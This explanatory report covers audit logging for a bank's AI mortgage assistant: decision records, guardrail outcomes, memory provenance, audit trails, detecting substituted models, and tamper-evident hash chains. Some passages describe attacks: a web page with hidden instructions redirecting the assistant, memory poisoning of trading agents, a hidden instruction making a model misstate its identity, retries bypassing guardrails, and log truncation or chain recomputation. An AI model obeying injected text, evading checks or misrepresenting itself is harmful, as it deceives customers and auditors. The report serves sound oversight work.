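In April, the bank loaded a new rate sheet into the assistant's index under the old identifier. If the March record had said only "rate sheet, passage 14", a reviewer following that reference in September would have found an interest-only rate of 4.6%, compared it with the 4.1% in the disputed answer, and concluded that the model had misquoted the rate, when it had quoted the March sheet correctly. A broken reference would have done less harm, because the reviewer would have known that something was missing.

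Rebuilding an index can also break references, even when no document has changed. An index holds passages that software cuts from documents to a configured length. If engineers shorten the passages from 500 words to 300, an older reference to passage 14 will point to different text. Overwriting documents causes a similar problem. If a shared folder keeps only the latest version of a file, every older reference to that file will point to the new text.

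The assembled prompt is the easiest input to lose, because it never existed as a document. The software built it from a template, the customer's data and settings such as how many earlier turns to include. Rebuilding a March prompt in September requires the template, data, settings and assembly code as they were in March. If the software included the last ten turns in March but now includes twenty, a prompt rebuilt with the current settings will contain text that the model never received. Storing the prompt as sent makes rebuilding it unnecessary.

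A hash lets a reviewer check whether a text is the one the assistant used, but not recover the text if it is lost. If the March record includes a hash of passage 14, the reviewer can hash the current text, see that the two hashes differ, and know not to rely on the current text. If somebody then finds a copy of the February rate sheet in an old email, the reviewer can use the recorded hash to check whether its passage 14 matches the one the assistant used, character for character.

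The bank can combine the methods by storing each distinct text once, under its own hash, and citing that hash in the decision records. A changed rate sheet then gets a new hash and cannot silently replace the old one. This works only if nobody deletes a text that a record still cites, and a single deletion could damage thousands of records.

OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern keep content in a separate store and put references to it in the trace, partly so that different people can have access to each. Its guidance still lists a common way of recording these references as a "TODO", so each organisation has to design its own. How long the bank may lawfully keep customers' text also limits the choice.

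### Storage and sampling

Storing content is cheaper than many teams expect. Assume that the complete record of an average answer takes 32 kilobytes, which is enough for roughly 5,000 words of English. Then

200,000 answers × 32 kilobytes = 6.4 gigabytes a month,

or about 77 gigabytes a year. A 128-gigabyte memory stick would hold 20 months of it.

The estimate depends on how many times the assistant calls the model. Each call usually resends the whole prompt, so an answer that takes four calls could need four copies, and the monthly total could rise to 25.6 gigabytes. Storing repeated text only once would reduce the total. If 20 of the 32 kilobytes are standing instructions and product passages that recur across customers, the text unique to each answer comes to 2.4 gigabytes a month. Scanned payslips or recorded calls would need more space. For text, though, the strength of the cost objection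 depends mainly on where the bank stores the data, since monitoring platforms can charge far more per gigabyte than plain file storage. They may also limit the size of a single entry.

Teams control the cost of traces by sampling. At a sampling rate of 1%, any one disputed answer has a 1% chance of having a trace. If 50 customers complain about answers from March, the chance that the bank has no trace for any of them is about 61% (0.99^50). A full conversation is even less likely to be kept. If the sampler decides separately for each of five requests, the chance of keeping all five is one in ten billion.

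The sampler often decides whether to keep a trace when the request begins, before the outcome is known. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available at that moment for a call to a model: the type of operation, the provider, the model requested, and the server's address and port. All of these could be identical for every mortgage answer the assistant gives. A sampler that waits for the request to finish can use more information. A rule to keep every trace with a blocked draft would have saved the one from 3 March, but it would not have saved a trace of an unsuitable recommendation that no guardrail detected, which is arguably the case the bank should worry about most.

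The remedy is to write the decision record for every answer and sample only the traces used for debugging. OpenTelemetry's conventions partly support this by allowing for a hook, a piece of the bank's own code that receives the instructions, inputs and outputs of each model call and can send them to separate storage. Instrumentation that supports a hook should run it whether or not the sampler keeps the trace. The suggested place for the reference to the stored content is the span, which is lost if it isn't sampled, so the bank's hook should also write the answer's identifier into the stored content. The hook covers only what passes to and from the model, so recording access decisions and document versions requires separate code.

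### What OpenTelemetry's conventions record

A convention is an agreed name and format for a field, which lets one tool read what another has written. The most recent account of their status is Wang (2026), *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for a company that sells software for routing model traffic. OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. They now define memory operations as well as model calls, retrieval and tool use. Capture of message content is still off by default.

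The table compares the decision record with the span definitions that OpenTelemetry published before the move.

| Part of the decision record | What the conventions provide | Default |
|---|---|---|
| User message, earlier turns, instructions | The messages in the order sent, and the system instructions | Off |
| Retrieval query | The query text | Off |
| Document identifiers | An identifier and a relevance score for each document | Off |
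| Document versions | No named field | None |
| Access decisions | No named field | None |
| Tool called | The tool's name and an identifier for the call | On |
| Tool arguments and results | A field for each | Off |
| Output | The messages that the model returned | Off |
| Human edits or approval | No named field | None |
| Model, settings and token counts | A field for each | On |

Only two fields are required for every model call: the type of operation and the provider. A span could meet that minimum while recording little more than the time of a chat request and the company that provided the model. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, shows how a developer can set up tracing for OpenAI's Python library with one line of code, but notes that capturing prompts and completions takes a separate, explicit step. A bank that installs only the standard tooling will therefore have operational telemetry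 with a few AI-specific labels.

OpenTelemetry's default is reasonable because prompts are often large and likely to contain personal data, and the people who monitor a service may have no legitimate reason to read customers' messages. The conventions are also a minimum, so the bank can add its own fields for document versions and approvals, though other suppliers' tools may not support them.

Even with capture turned on, the record may not be a faithful copy, because instrumentation may let users filter or shorten messages. If the bank's hook removes account numbers before storage, the span, like the stored copy, should hold the altered text, although the model received the original. An auditor who finds a gap in the recorded prompt needs to be able to tell whether the software removed text from the log or never sent it to the model. A marker at each removal, together with a hash of the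 original, would be enough. The output field holds what the model returned, so the text that reached the customer has to come from another source.

### Ten signals in research on trading agents

The gaps in these conventions could reflect engineers' priorities. Academic researchers who study agents have no service to keep running, so they might be expected to record decisions more fully. Ren and colleagues tested this for trading agents by checking each study for ten signals. A signal counted only if the study used it as evidence about the agent's behaviour. For example, comparing behaviour before and after a training cutoff counted as recording the model's version, but naming the model in the description of the experiment did not. The table lists the signals from most to least commonly recorded, with a counterpart for the mortgage assistant.

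| Signal | What counted | Counterpart at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Stated reasons, debate or confidence kept as evidence | The model's explanation of its recommendation |
| Time-stamped inputs | What was available at each decision date | Documents and income figure, with times |
| Model version and configuration | Behaviour tied to a version, training cutoff or configuration | The configuration in force |
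| Messages between agents | Messages or coordination | A request from the assistant to a search agent |
| Evaluation over time | Repeated evaluation as outcomes arrive | Later arrears, set against the advice |
| State and memory | Changes to memory, beliefs, positions or ledger | The stored note about a second property |
| Order linked to intent | Each order tied to its rationale, intent or authorization | The recommendation tied to the request and the checks that released it |
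| Human intervention | Approvals, overrides, feedback or referrals | An adviser's edit |
| External records | Exchange, broker, blockchain or settled-market records | The outside company's log of income checks |
| Identical-input replay | Reruns on the same inputs | A rerun of the customer's question |

No study recorded more than three of the five signals that Ren and colleagues consider necessary to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded real money, and NextFund, a platform for tracking AI-run portfolios, recorded inputs, reasoning and order links. FinAbstain, a forecasting system that can decline to answer, recorded inputs, reasoning and referrals to a person. Another design, which removes the model's authority to trade, recorded order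 links, approvals and the policy version, but not the reasoning. Many studies recorded none of the five.

The result reflects what the papers describe more than what the trading systems record, because a system may log far more than its designers use as evidence. The five signals also cover only the inputs and human intervention in Ren and colleagues' own definition of reconstruction, and leave out its retrieved context, tool calls and output. None of the ten signals is devoted to tool calls, so if the bank adopted the ten as its checklist, it could pass without logging the figures that went into the affordability calculator.

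### Memory that carries a mistake forward

The repayment plan in the March answer came from a conversation on 12 January, when the customer typed that they "might sell the flat by then". A summarising step turned this into "Customer will repay the loan by selling a second property", which the assistant stored. Seven weeks later, the suitability check blocked a draft because it had no repayment plan, and the assistant added the stored one. The March conversation looks normal because the mistake is in the stored summary, which the system generated from a session that nobody is investigating.

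Memory thus makes the decision record of one answer depend on the records of others. The bank needs to log each write, with the conversation it came from and the original wording, and each read, with the text at that time. An auditor can then use the writes to trace the note back to January, and the reads to find every later answer that had the note in its context, without reviewing the rest. In the Nvidia example, Ren and colleagues trace the false belief forward to orders on the third and fifth days and show that a bond trade on the fourth day was unaffected. They found no design that records which later decisions relied on which belief.

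The trading studies in the survey suggest that such faults can be serious and hard to notice. In one, tampering with an agent's stored state led to a 61% loss without setting off the usual safeguards, and poisoned memory persisted from one session to the next. In another, the median financial loss from a successful attack was zero, so a reviewer who looked only at losing trades would have missed many compromised decisions. These were deliberate attacks in test settings, so they do not show how often ordinary summaries go wrong, but they suggest that the bank should not rely on complaints to reveal a faulty stored memory.

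Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They found that research concentrates on storing and retrieving this information and gives less attention to governing it, repairing it or giving it up. They call validating an item before storage "the missing gate", and describe rollback, or undoing a bad item together with what followed from it, as the rarest capability. The survey does not claim to be exhaustive, but one would expect this imbalance in a field that mostly scores memory by whether the agent can recall a fact.

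They propose asking six questions about every stored item. For the note of 12 January, the bank would ask what entitles it to influence a recommendation (authority), and whether the assistant may use it for mortgages or only for small talk (scope). It would ask whether the customer can correct the note (mutability), which message and which summarising step produced it (provenance), and whether the bank can withdraw it along with the advice based on it (recoverability). Finally, it would ask what kind of thing the note is (actionability). The customer had expressed a possibility, and the assistant treated it as a commitment. An auditor cannot answer most of these questions if the software stores only a sentence and a date.

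Deleting the note may not remove its effects either. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted item can survive in summaries made from it. An old summary can also override newer evidence because it matches the search more closely. So the application should record which memories it placed in the prompt, as well as the contents of the memory store.

A logged read still proves only that the note was in the prompt. The model might have recommended the same mortgage without it. Wang and colleagues also distinguish what influenced an answer from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without giving a valid reason for it, so an auditor who treats every item in the context as a justification will wrongly conclude that a repayment plan supported the March answer.

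### Authority passed between users, agents and tools

The first row of the decision record lists one customer acting on their own behalf. This is enough when one person's request leads to one chain of steps, but not when the assistant can hand work to other agents, retry in the background, or serve both a customer and an adviser on the same application.

Mishra and Sharad, of the log-analysis company Splunk, use "delegation" to mean authority that a person or service grants to an agent and that outlasts any single request. A log that omits this grant is ambiguous in the same way as the three reads of the income file. In one of their examples, the same five events look like one task when an investigator groups them by time, two tasks when grouped by application and five when grouped by trace.

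The proposed remedy requires every event to record four things: an identifier for the delegation, the identifier of the parent delegation it came from, the agent that acted, and the authenticated person or service behind it. The parent identifier lets an auditor trace a search agent's reading of an income file back to the customer's original request. Ordinary audit logs record neither the delegation nor where it came from. OpenTelemetry traces can carry a delegation identifier as an extra label, but no rule defines what it means, who may issue it, or what its absence implies.

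Mishra and Sharad simulated three kinds of workflow to test conventional ways of grouping events. In two of them, a typical delegation broke into 35 or 55 unconnected pieces, and the least ambiguous of the three comparison methods recovered a median of only 6% and 4% of a delegation's events. The other two methods recovered nearly everything but mixed different delegations together. In the third workflow, a typical delegation stayed in one piece and the least ambiguous method worked well. The simulation was a stress test with invented traffic, and their own scheme scored perfectly by design, because every event it covers already records which delegation it belongs to. If the bank's assistant handles each request in a single unbroken trace, ordinary logs may be enough to group its events for now.

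Where the bank needs the identifier, it should come from a gateway, which is software that sits between the agents and their tools, rather than from the agents. An agent that labels its own actions could attach them to the wrong customer, either by mistake or because a malicious document influenced it. However, the gateway records only the calls that pass through it, so it misses any an agent makes by another route.

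Even a correct identifier does not show what the customer wanted. If a retrieved web page contains hidden instructions and the assistant obeys them by opening another file, the log will correctly record that action under the customer's delegation, even though the customer never asked for it. To discover this, the auditor has to read the text of the page as the assistant received it.

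## Recording the policies, configuration and approvals in force

The decision record for 3 March identifies the configuration in force as number 43. That number is useful only if the bank kept a history of what configuration 43 contained, how it differed from configuration 42, and who approved the change. The history also has to connect to the bank's rules, because a configuration can match what the engineers intended and still omit something the rules require.

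### Written, implemented and applied policy

The bank's income-check rule exists in three forms. The written policy, in version 4 of a rulebook, requires an income check before any recommendation. The implemented policy is whatever the assistant's prompts, guardrails and access rules do to carry out that requirement. From 24 February they did nothing to carry it out, because the lending team had removed the instruction to check income. The applied policy is what happened when the assistant gave a particular answer. On 3 March it recommended a mortgage without an income check.

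Implemented policy can stop matching written policy even if nobody deletes anything. For example, compliance staff may publish a new version of a rule, and nobody may update the prompts to match. A decision record may show that a check is missing from an answer, but not whether the configuration ever included that check. To establish that, the bank needs a register that links each version of a rule to the components that implement it. Anyone comparing the register with the new configuration on 24 February would have seen that no component implemented the income rule any longer.

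Applied policy can differ from implemented policy because some controls can fail or be bypassed. The model may not follow an instruction in a prompt, whereas an access rule in the customer database applies whatever text the model generates. A guardrail can fail to respond in time, and a retry can take a route that bypasses it. The configuration is the same whether or not these failures occur, so only the decision record, which gives the result of each check on each answer, can reveal them.

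An answer can also comply with the written policy when nothing implements it. After 24 February the income-check tool was still available, and the model may sometimes have called it unprompted, so some answers may have complied by chance. An auditor who sampled only those answers would find no breach and might conclude that the control worked.

Written policies also change, so each version needs a start and an end date. If the bank adopted version 5 in June, a reviewer in September must still judge the March answer by version 4. ISACA argues more generally that review boards and published principles express intent but cannot prove that a system behaved correctly "at the moment it mattered".

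### Six outcomes of a guardrail

Many systems log a guardrail only when it intervenes, so they have no record of whether a draft passed the check or never reached it. The bank should record at least six outcomes separately.

| Outcome | What happened | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The check ran and released the draft | Version of the check, score, pass mark |
| Block | The check ran and stopped the draft | The reason, the stopped text and what the assistant did next |
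| Alteration | The check changed the draft | The text before and after |
| Override | The check blocked the draft, and a person or another rule released it | Who released it, on what authority and why |
| Timeout or error | The check started but returned no result | Whether the software released or held the draft |
| Not run | The check never started | Whether someone had switched it off, a fallback skipped it, or it did not apply |

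Suppose the assistant writes 6,500 first drafts in a day. The suitability check passes 6,240 and blocks 130. Another 104 time out, and 26 take a fallback route that skips the check. If the software logs only blocks, an auditor can't distinguish the 130 unchecked drafts from the 6,240 that passed. Whether the unchecked drafts reached customers depends on whether the software is set to "fail open", releasing a draft when the check gives no result, or "fail closed", holding it back.

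A log that records only blocks can also mislead managers. When the check's server is slow, more drafts time out and fewer get blocked, so the assistant would appear to have improved on a chart of blocks. Overrides need their own entry because changing a draft's status from "blocked" to "released" erases the evidence that the check blocked the draft and somebody overruled it.

On 3 March the suitability check blocked the first draft and passed the second. The check gives each draft a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a pass mark. The bank recorded the pass but not the score, which limits what anyone can conclude about the answer.

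### A trail of changes and approvals

The decision record covers one answer, so it misses changes made to the system between answers, often in tools that the assistant never touches, such as a ticket queue or a manager's inbox. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes collecting these changes in an audit trail, a tamper-evident record that lists technical changes and human decisions together in time order. One of the paper's two motivating examples closely resembles the mortgage case. A fictional bank's assistant, BankGPT, steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators have to piece together versions and approvals from configuration files, experiment trackers and email.

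The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose covers a model's whole life. It begins with the training data and development of the underlying model, which for most deployers happens at the provider. The deployer's own entries start when it selects a model, and record the exact version, its source and licence, the intended and excluded uses, and who is responsible for it. The next entries cover adaptation, either by further training or by writing prompts and connecting documents and tools, together with the test results and the decision to release. At deployment, the trail records what went live, for whom, with which settings, and who can change it or roll it back. During operation, it records monitoring results, incidents and remedies. A team that never retrains its model still has adaptation events to record, because Ojewale and colleagues treat prompts, retrieval indexes, tool definitions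 and safety policies as versioned assets, and who changed them and when must be recorded.

The architecture has three layers:

- **Capture** consists of small pieces of code, called emitters, that sit in existing tools and write an event when something happens. People can enter their decisions through a command-line form.
- **Store** keeps the events in an append-only sequence, with hashes that link each to the one before.
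- **Use** lets an auditor check the sequence for tampering, filter it by deployment, compare two versions, and export a selection. The exports can themselves become events, so that the trail also shows who inspected the evidence.

Every event has the same core fields: an event identifier, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form field for details, the two linking hashes and an optional signature. Industries can add requirements in a profile. For example, a profile for high-risk uses might require an approval event before any event that marks a completed deployment.

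Human decisions come in three types. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control, within explicit limits of time or scope. An attestation is somebody's assurance that, for example, the evaluation is complete or the licence covers the intended use. Each record includes the decision's owner, a rationale or statement, what the decision applies to and under which constraints, and references to supporting documents.

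The lending manager approved the removal of the income-check instruction on 24 February, but the written rule still required the check. The change therefore needed a waiver rather than an approval, with an end date and a sign-off from someone with authority over the rule. If the bank records every sign-off as "approved", an auditor cannot tell which decisions followed the rules and which made exceptions to them.

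A deployer should add an identifier for the written policy and a link from each change to the approval that permitted it, since the core fields include neither. Without that link, an auditor would have to match changes to approvals by deployment and date, and someone could argue that last year's approval of the whole assistant covers this month's guardrail edit. The bank can add both with a profile that gives each configuration its own number and requires every change event to cite an approval and a policy version. The paper's list of operational events also has only one type for guardrails, "GuardrailTriggered", so passes, timeouts and checks that never ran would need their own types.

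The design is a proof of concept and has not been evaluated in the field. Ojewale and colleagues implemented part of it in a small open-source Python library, which they describe as deliberately short of a full governance platform. The library shows that developers can attach emitters to common tools with a few lines of code. It remains untested whether staff enter waivers honestly on a busy day, or whether auditors reach better findings with the trail than without it, and the paper leaves such questions to future field studies.

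### The timeline around 3 March

In September, a reviewer at the bank takes the deployment identifier from the decision record and filters the trail for every event with that identifier. The invented example below shows the result, leaving out routine monitoring.

| Time | Event type | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December, 15:20 | Approval | The head of retail risk approves configuration 41 for web customers, with a suitability pass mark of 0.80 |
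| 10 December, 06:00 | DeploymentCompleted | Configuration 41 goes live |
| 24 February, 10:05 | Approval | The lending manager approves removing the income-check instruction |
| 24 February, 11:30 | ServingConfigChanged | Configuration 42 replaces 41, without the instruction |
| 1 March, 22:47 | ServingConfigChanged | Configuration 43 replaces 42 and lowers the suitability pass mark from 0.80 to 0.70; the actor is an engineer's account |
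| 3 March, 14:12:11 | GuardrailTriggered | The suitability check blocks draft 1 |
| 3 March, 14:12:19 | InferenceResponseMetadata | The assistant delivers the answer under configuration 43 |

The edit made on the night of Sunday 1 March has no approval event, so an unapproved configuration was live when the customer received the answer. This breached the bank's rule on approvals, whether or not the advice was sound. By then, configuration 43 had been running for 39 hours and, at the assistant's usual rate, would have produced more than 10,000 other answers. An approval dated 5 March would not cure the breach, because approval must come before a configuration goes live.

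The proof depends on the trail being complete. If managers sometimes approve changes by email, a missing event may mean only that nobody recorded the approval. The bank can remove this doubt by making it a rule that an approval counts only once it is in the trail. An email found later might then excuse the engineer, but the configuration would still have gone live in breach of the procedure.

The timeline does not prove that the edit caused the answer. The bank did not record the second draft's score, so the reviewer can't tell whether the edit affected it. A draft scoring 0.75 would have failed under the old pass mark and passed under the new one, while a draft scoring 0.90 would have passed under both. Even if the score was 0.75, the assistant might have responded to another block by writing a third draft recommending the same loan. Other possible causes include the search that covered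 only interest-only mortgages, the stored note about a second property and the missing income check. A replay under the recorded configuration can test some of them.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their trail gives chronology and structure, "but not causal explanation". In their version of the example, the bank still has to analyse logs and interview staff, but the interviews can start from established facts. The reviewer can ask the engineer why the pass mark changed at 22:47 on a Sunday, instead of asking the whole team whether anyone remembers a change.

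### Which model ran

The bank makes its own changes to prompts and guardrails, so it can log them. But the model runs on the provider's computers. The model name in configuration 43 identifies the model the bank requests, and the model behind that name can change in several ways.

Some names are aliases that the provider points at whichever version is current. Dated or numbered versions are safer, but they don't settle the matter. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a name with a version number in it, to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Together announced the redirection in its changelog, so a customer who read the changelog would have known. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected it from outside, along with changes at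 seven other endpoints, among 53 that they monitored for 23 days. (An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider.)

The method reads only the text that an endpoint returns. It looks for prompts on which two possible next words are almost exactly tied, so that even a tiny change to the model makes one of the words disappear from the answers. Finding suitable prompts took trial and error, but 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints searched had at least one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

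A related method needs more access but has been tested for longer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They averaged over a day the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens, because these fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed the model, and compared the averages. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. Of the providers they asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

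These 37 changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. At least one looks like a superficial change in how the endpoint displayed tokens. All but three involved openly available models, which many companies host, and the 19 endpoints at OpenAI showed none. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returned the probabilities.

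A provider can also change a model's behaviour by accident or without changing the model itself. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. Three times that year, rogue employees or a faulty update exposed users of xAI's Grok on X to a modified system prompt. The model name would have stayed the same throughout each incident.

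### Testing for a substituted model

A provider or an intermediary might also serve a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the obvious ways of detecting this and found most of them weak. It paid particular attention to quantized models, copies that store their parameters at lower precision to save memory. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, although earlier work had reached about 98% for models from different families. Benchmark scores also barely changed, with one 70-billion-parameter Llama model scoring 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantized copy 77.8%. Asking the model what it is reveals its family at best, and a hidden instruction to claim another name often prevents even that.

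Model substitution is harder to detect when a provider mixes the substitute's answers with those of the genuine model. Cai and colleagues tested a statistical comparison of a suspect service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. When only 20% of the service's answers came from a quantized model, the test flagged the service about as often as it would falsely flag a genuine one. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

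Honest providers also make substitution harder to identify, because they run the same model with different settings, numerical precision and default instructions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that prompts a service for random digits or coin tosses and uses the model's characteristic biases as a fingerprint. For pairs of models that differed clearly enough, the test caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. It could also estimate the substituted share to within four percentage points if the substitute had already been fingerprinted. But the test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model. It had detected real differences caused by precision and low-level software, which a customer could easily mistake for fraud.

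*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a test in which the auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and scores how surprising each returned answer is under it. Legitimate variation in settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers that remain more than three standard deviations too surprising and compares the count with a threshold set from many legitimate configurations. On 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in fees, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, calibrated in the same way, detected no substitutions in the settings where the paper compared them.

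The previous release of the same model was the hardest to detect. When the model's own developer served that release and the answers were long, the test almost never detected it, even if it made up a quarter of the traffic. For a bank, a provider quietly serving an older release is probably a more realistic worry than one substituting a model from another family. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions, so a flag needs an explanation but doesn't by itself prove deceit.

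Such a test requires the claimed model's parameters, which the leading commercial providers do not release. The same limit applies to the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which nobody had tried against a provider that knows how the test works. For closed models, an auditor can compare a reseller with the official service, as *KBF* (2026) does by probing facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Across 16 endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and rejected none of the 16 controls. But this approach takes the official service as the standard, so it cannot help an auditor who doubts the official service.

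The strongest evidence of actual substitution comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints at three such services, 11 failed a fingerprint test. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. One Gemini model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% through the official service to about 37% through the resellers. On endpoints that the researchers had set up themselves, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions, so a match with another model is evidence of what is running but not proof.

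These findings show that a model's name is weak evidence of which model is running, but not that major providers deliberately swap models. A bank with a direct contract is also in a different position from a researcher using a discount reseller. The tests need many answers to produce a result, and they describe the service only at the time of testing, so tests run in September could not establish which model wrote the answer of 3 March.

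### What a deployer can pin, log and demand

The bank can pin a dated model version instead of using an alias, and fix the sampling settings and system prompt. It can switch off automatic fallbacks to other models, or at least record each fallback as an event. If it hosts an open model, it can hash the parameter file at every start and log the result, so that an auditor can check the model's identity inside the bank.

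For every call, the application should log the model name it requested, the model name in the response, the provider's response identifier, the endpoint and the time. A mismatch between the two names immediately reveals an announced redirection. To look for unannounced changes, the bank can send a fixed set of short test prompts every hour and record the results in the audit trail. If the bank had started these tests when configuration 41 went live in December, the reviewer could look for a shift in the model's behaviour between then and the disputed answer. A jump on 2 March would justify further investigation, though a steady result would not prove that nothing had changed.

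*AEX* (2026) describes a way to sign the link between a request and its output, and a gateway in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) returned signed records for 30 live requests to a commercial model. Such records help in a dispute over what passed between the parties, but they don't establish which model produced the text because, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out, a signed receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion.

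Stronger proof could come from a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can certify which code and model it is running. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput by less than 3%, though replies took about 16% longer to begin. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the model services of Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not offer customers such certificates, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents this kind of confidential processing. The customer would also have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the provider.

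The bank has to secure the rest in its contract before a dispute, because providers told researchers who asked afterwards very little. It can demand notice before a version is changed or retired, disclosure of changes to precision, filters and hidden instructions, and a list of any other companies that may process its requests. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) suggests that a fuller commitment could include a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, another of the sampling and filtering rules in force, and a signed log of every change to those rules. The bank should also secure the right to have the provider look up a response identifier months later and state in writing which version produced the response. The bank would still be relying on the provider's own account, but a false statement would be a breach of contract.

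## Making the records trustworthy and complete

On the bank's timeline, an engineer's account was used to lower the suitability pass mark two days before the disputed answer. By September the engineer may want to change that entry, and may have the access to do so. An auditor therefore must check whether anyone has altered the entries and whether any are missing. Cryptography helps a good deal with detecting alterations, but auditors have to find missing entries mostly by counting.

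### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

Changing one character of a text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Because the first entry has no previous hash to use, the Python library by Ojewale and colleagues substitutes the fixed word "GENESIS". The table shows a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

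| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 February: configuration 42 goes live | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 1 March: pass mark lowered from 0.80 to 0.70 | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 3 March: answer delivered under configuration 43 | b94a | 20d5 |

If somebody changes "0.70" to "0.80" in entry 2, a checking program recomputes the hash from the new content and gets 5f03, which doesn't match the stored b94a. The forger can store 5f03 instead, but entry 3 still contains b94a. Replacing it there changes the hash of entry 3's content, so entry 3's stored hash, 20d5, no longer matches. Each repair moves the mismatch to the next entry, so the forger has to keep updating entries to the end of the log.

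*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tests a small Python library that records AI workflows in such a chain. The test ran 500 random trials of each of four changes: editing a field, swapping two entries, deleting an entry and inserting a forged one. The library flagged all 2,000 changes. As Nakrani acknowledges, a chain detects such changes by design, so the test mainly shows that the code has no obvious bugs.

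### What a plain chain misses

A chain protects only the entries that somebody wrote. If the engineer had changed the pass mark through a tool that logs nothing, the entry for 3 March would cite 7c1e, and the chain would still verify.

A chain also does not protect its own end. If somebody deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still verify, because no later entry cites the missing hash. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) calls this a truncation attack and describes it as realistic, since intruders want to remove the latest entries, which may show how they got in. The paper identifies the weakness in a well-known design from *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999), whose abstract describes entries made before a break-in as "impossible to undetectably modify or destroy". An intruder could still delete final entries that the captured machine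 had not yet sent to a trusted server, unless the server knew how many to expect.

Someone who controls the whole store can also change entry 2 and recompute every later hash, as Nakrani acknowledges. In the largest *AuditWeave* test, recording each entry took about 39 microseconds (millionths of a second). At that speed, an administrator could rebuild a month's 200,000 records in about eight seconds.

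Finally, a chain preserves whatever is logged, whether or not it is true. If the assistant had logged the customer's income as "verified" when the customer had merely typed it in, an auditor would find that false entry intact.

### Signatures, custody, checkpoints and outside copies

The table shows how far four common remedies deal with these problems.

| Problem | Signatures | Separate custody | Published checkpoints | Records held by the receiving party |
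|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event never written | No | No | No | Yes, if the event reached that party |
| Tail cut off | Only with a signature over the whole log | Yes, unless the custodian does it | Yes, up to the last checkpoint | Yes, for events that reached that party |
| Chain recomputed | Yes, if the forger lacks the signing key | Yes, unless the custodian does it | Yes, up to the last checkpoint | Only where the two records conflict |
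| False statement | No, but they identify the signing system or person | No | No | Sometimes |

Making a digital signature requires a private key, and checking it requires the matching public key. If the application signs each entry and the store's administrator lacks the private key, the administrator can alter entries and recompute their hashes but cannot produce valid signatures for them. This protection disappears if the same people manage both the key and the store. Nian and colleagues also point out that a signature cannot show that a record was unaltered before it was signed, so if the bank signs its March records in September, the signatures protect them only from September onwards.

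Signing each log entry separately doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted the last entries, because the remaining signatures stay valid. Ma and Tsudik propose combining all the signatures into one that covers the whole log. Someone who deletes the last entries then can't feasibly compute the earlier signature that matches what remains. The software also regularly derives a new signing key from the old one through a one-way calculation and erases the old one, so an intruder who steals today's key cannot sign yesterday's entries. However, an administrator with last week's backup could still restore the old log together with its valid signature. To detect this, an outsider needs to know how long the log should be.

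Separate custody means the assistant's developers can add entries, but someone else controls the store. Ojewale and colleagues suggest write-once storage or, where several organisations contribute, a ledger run by a neutral party. This arrangement stops the engineer from altering the entry for 1 March, but the auditor has to trust the custodian.

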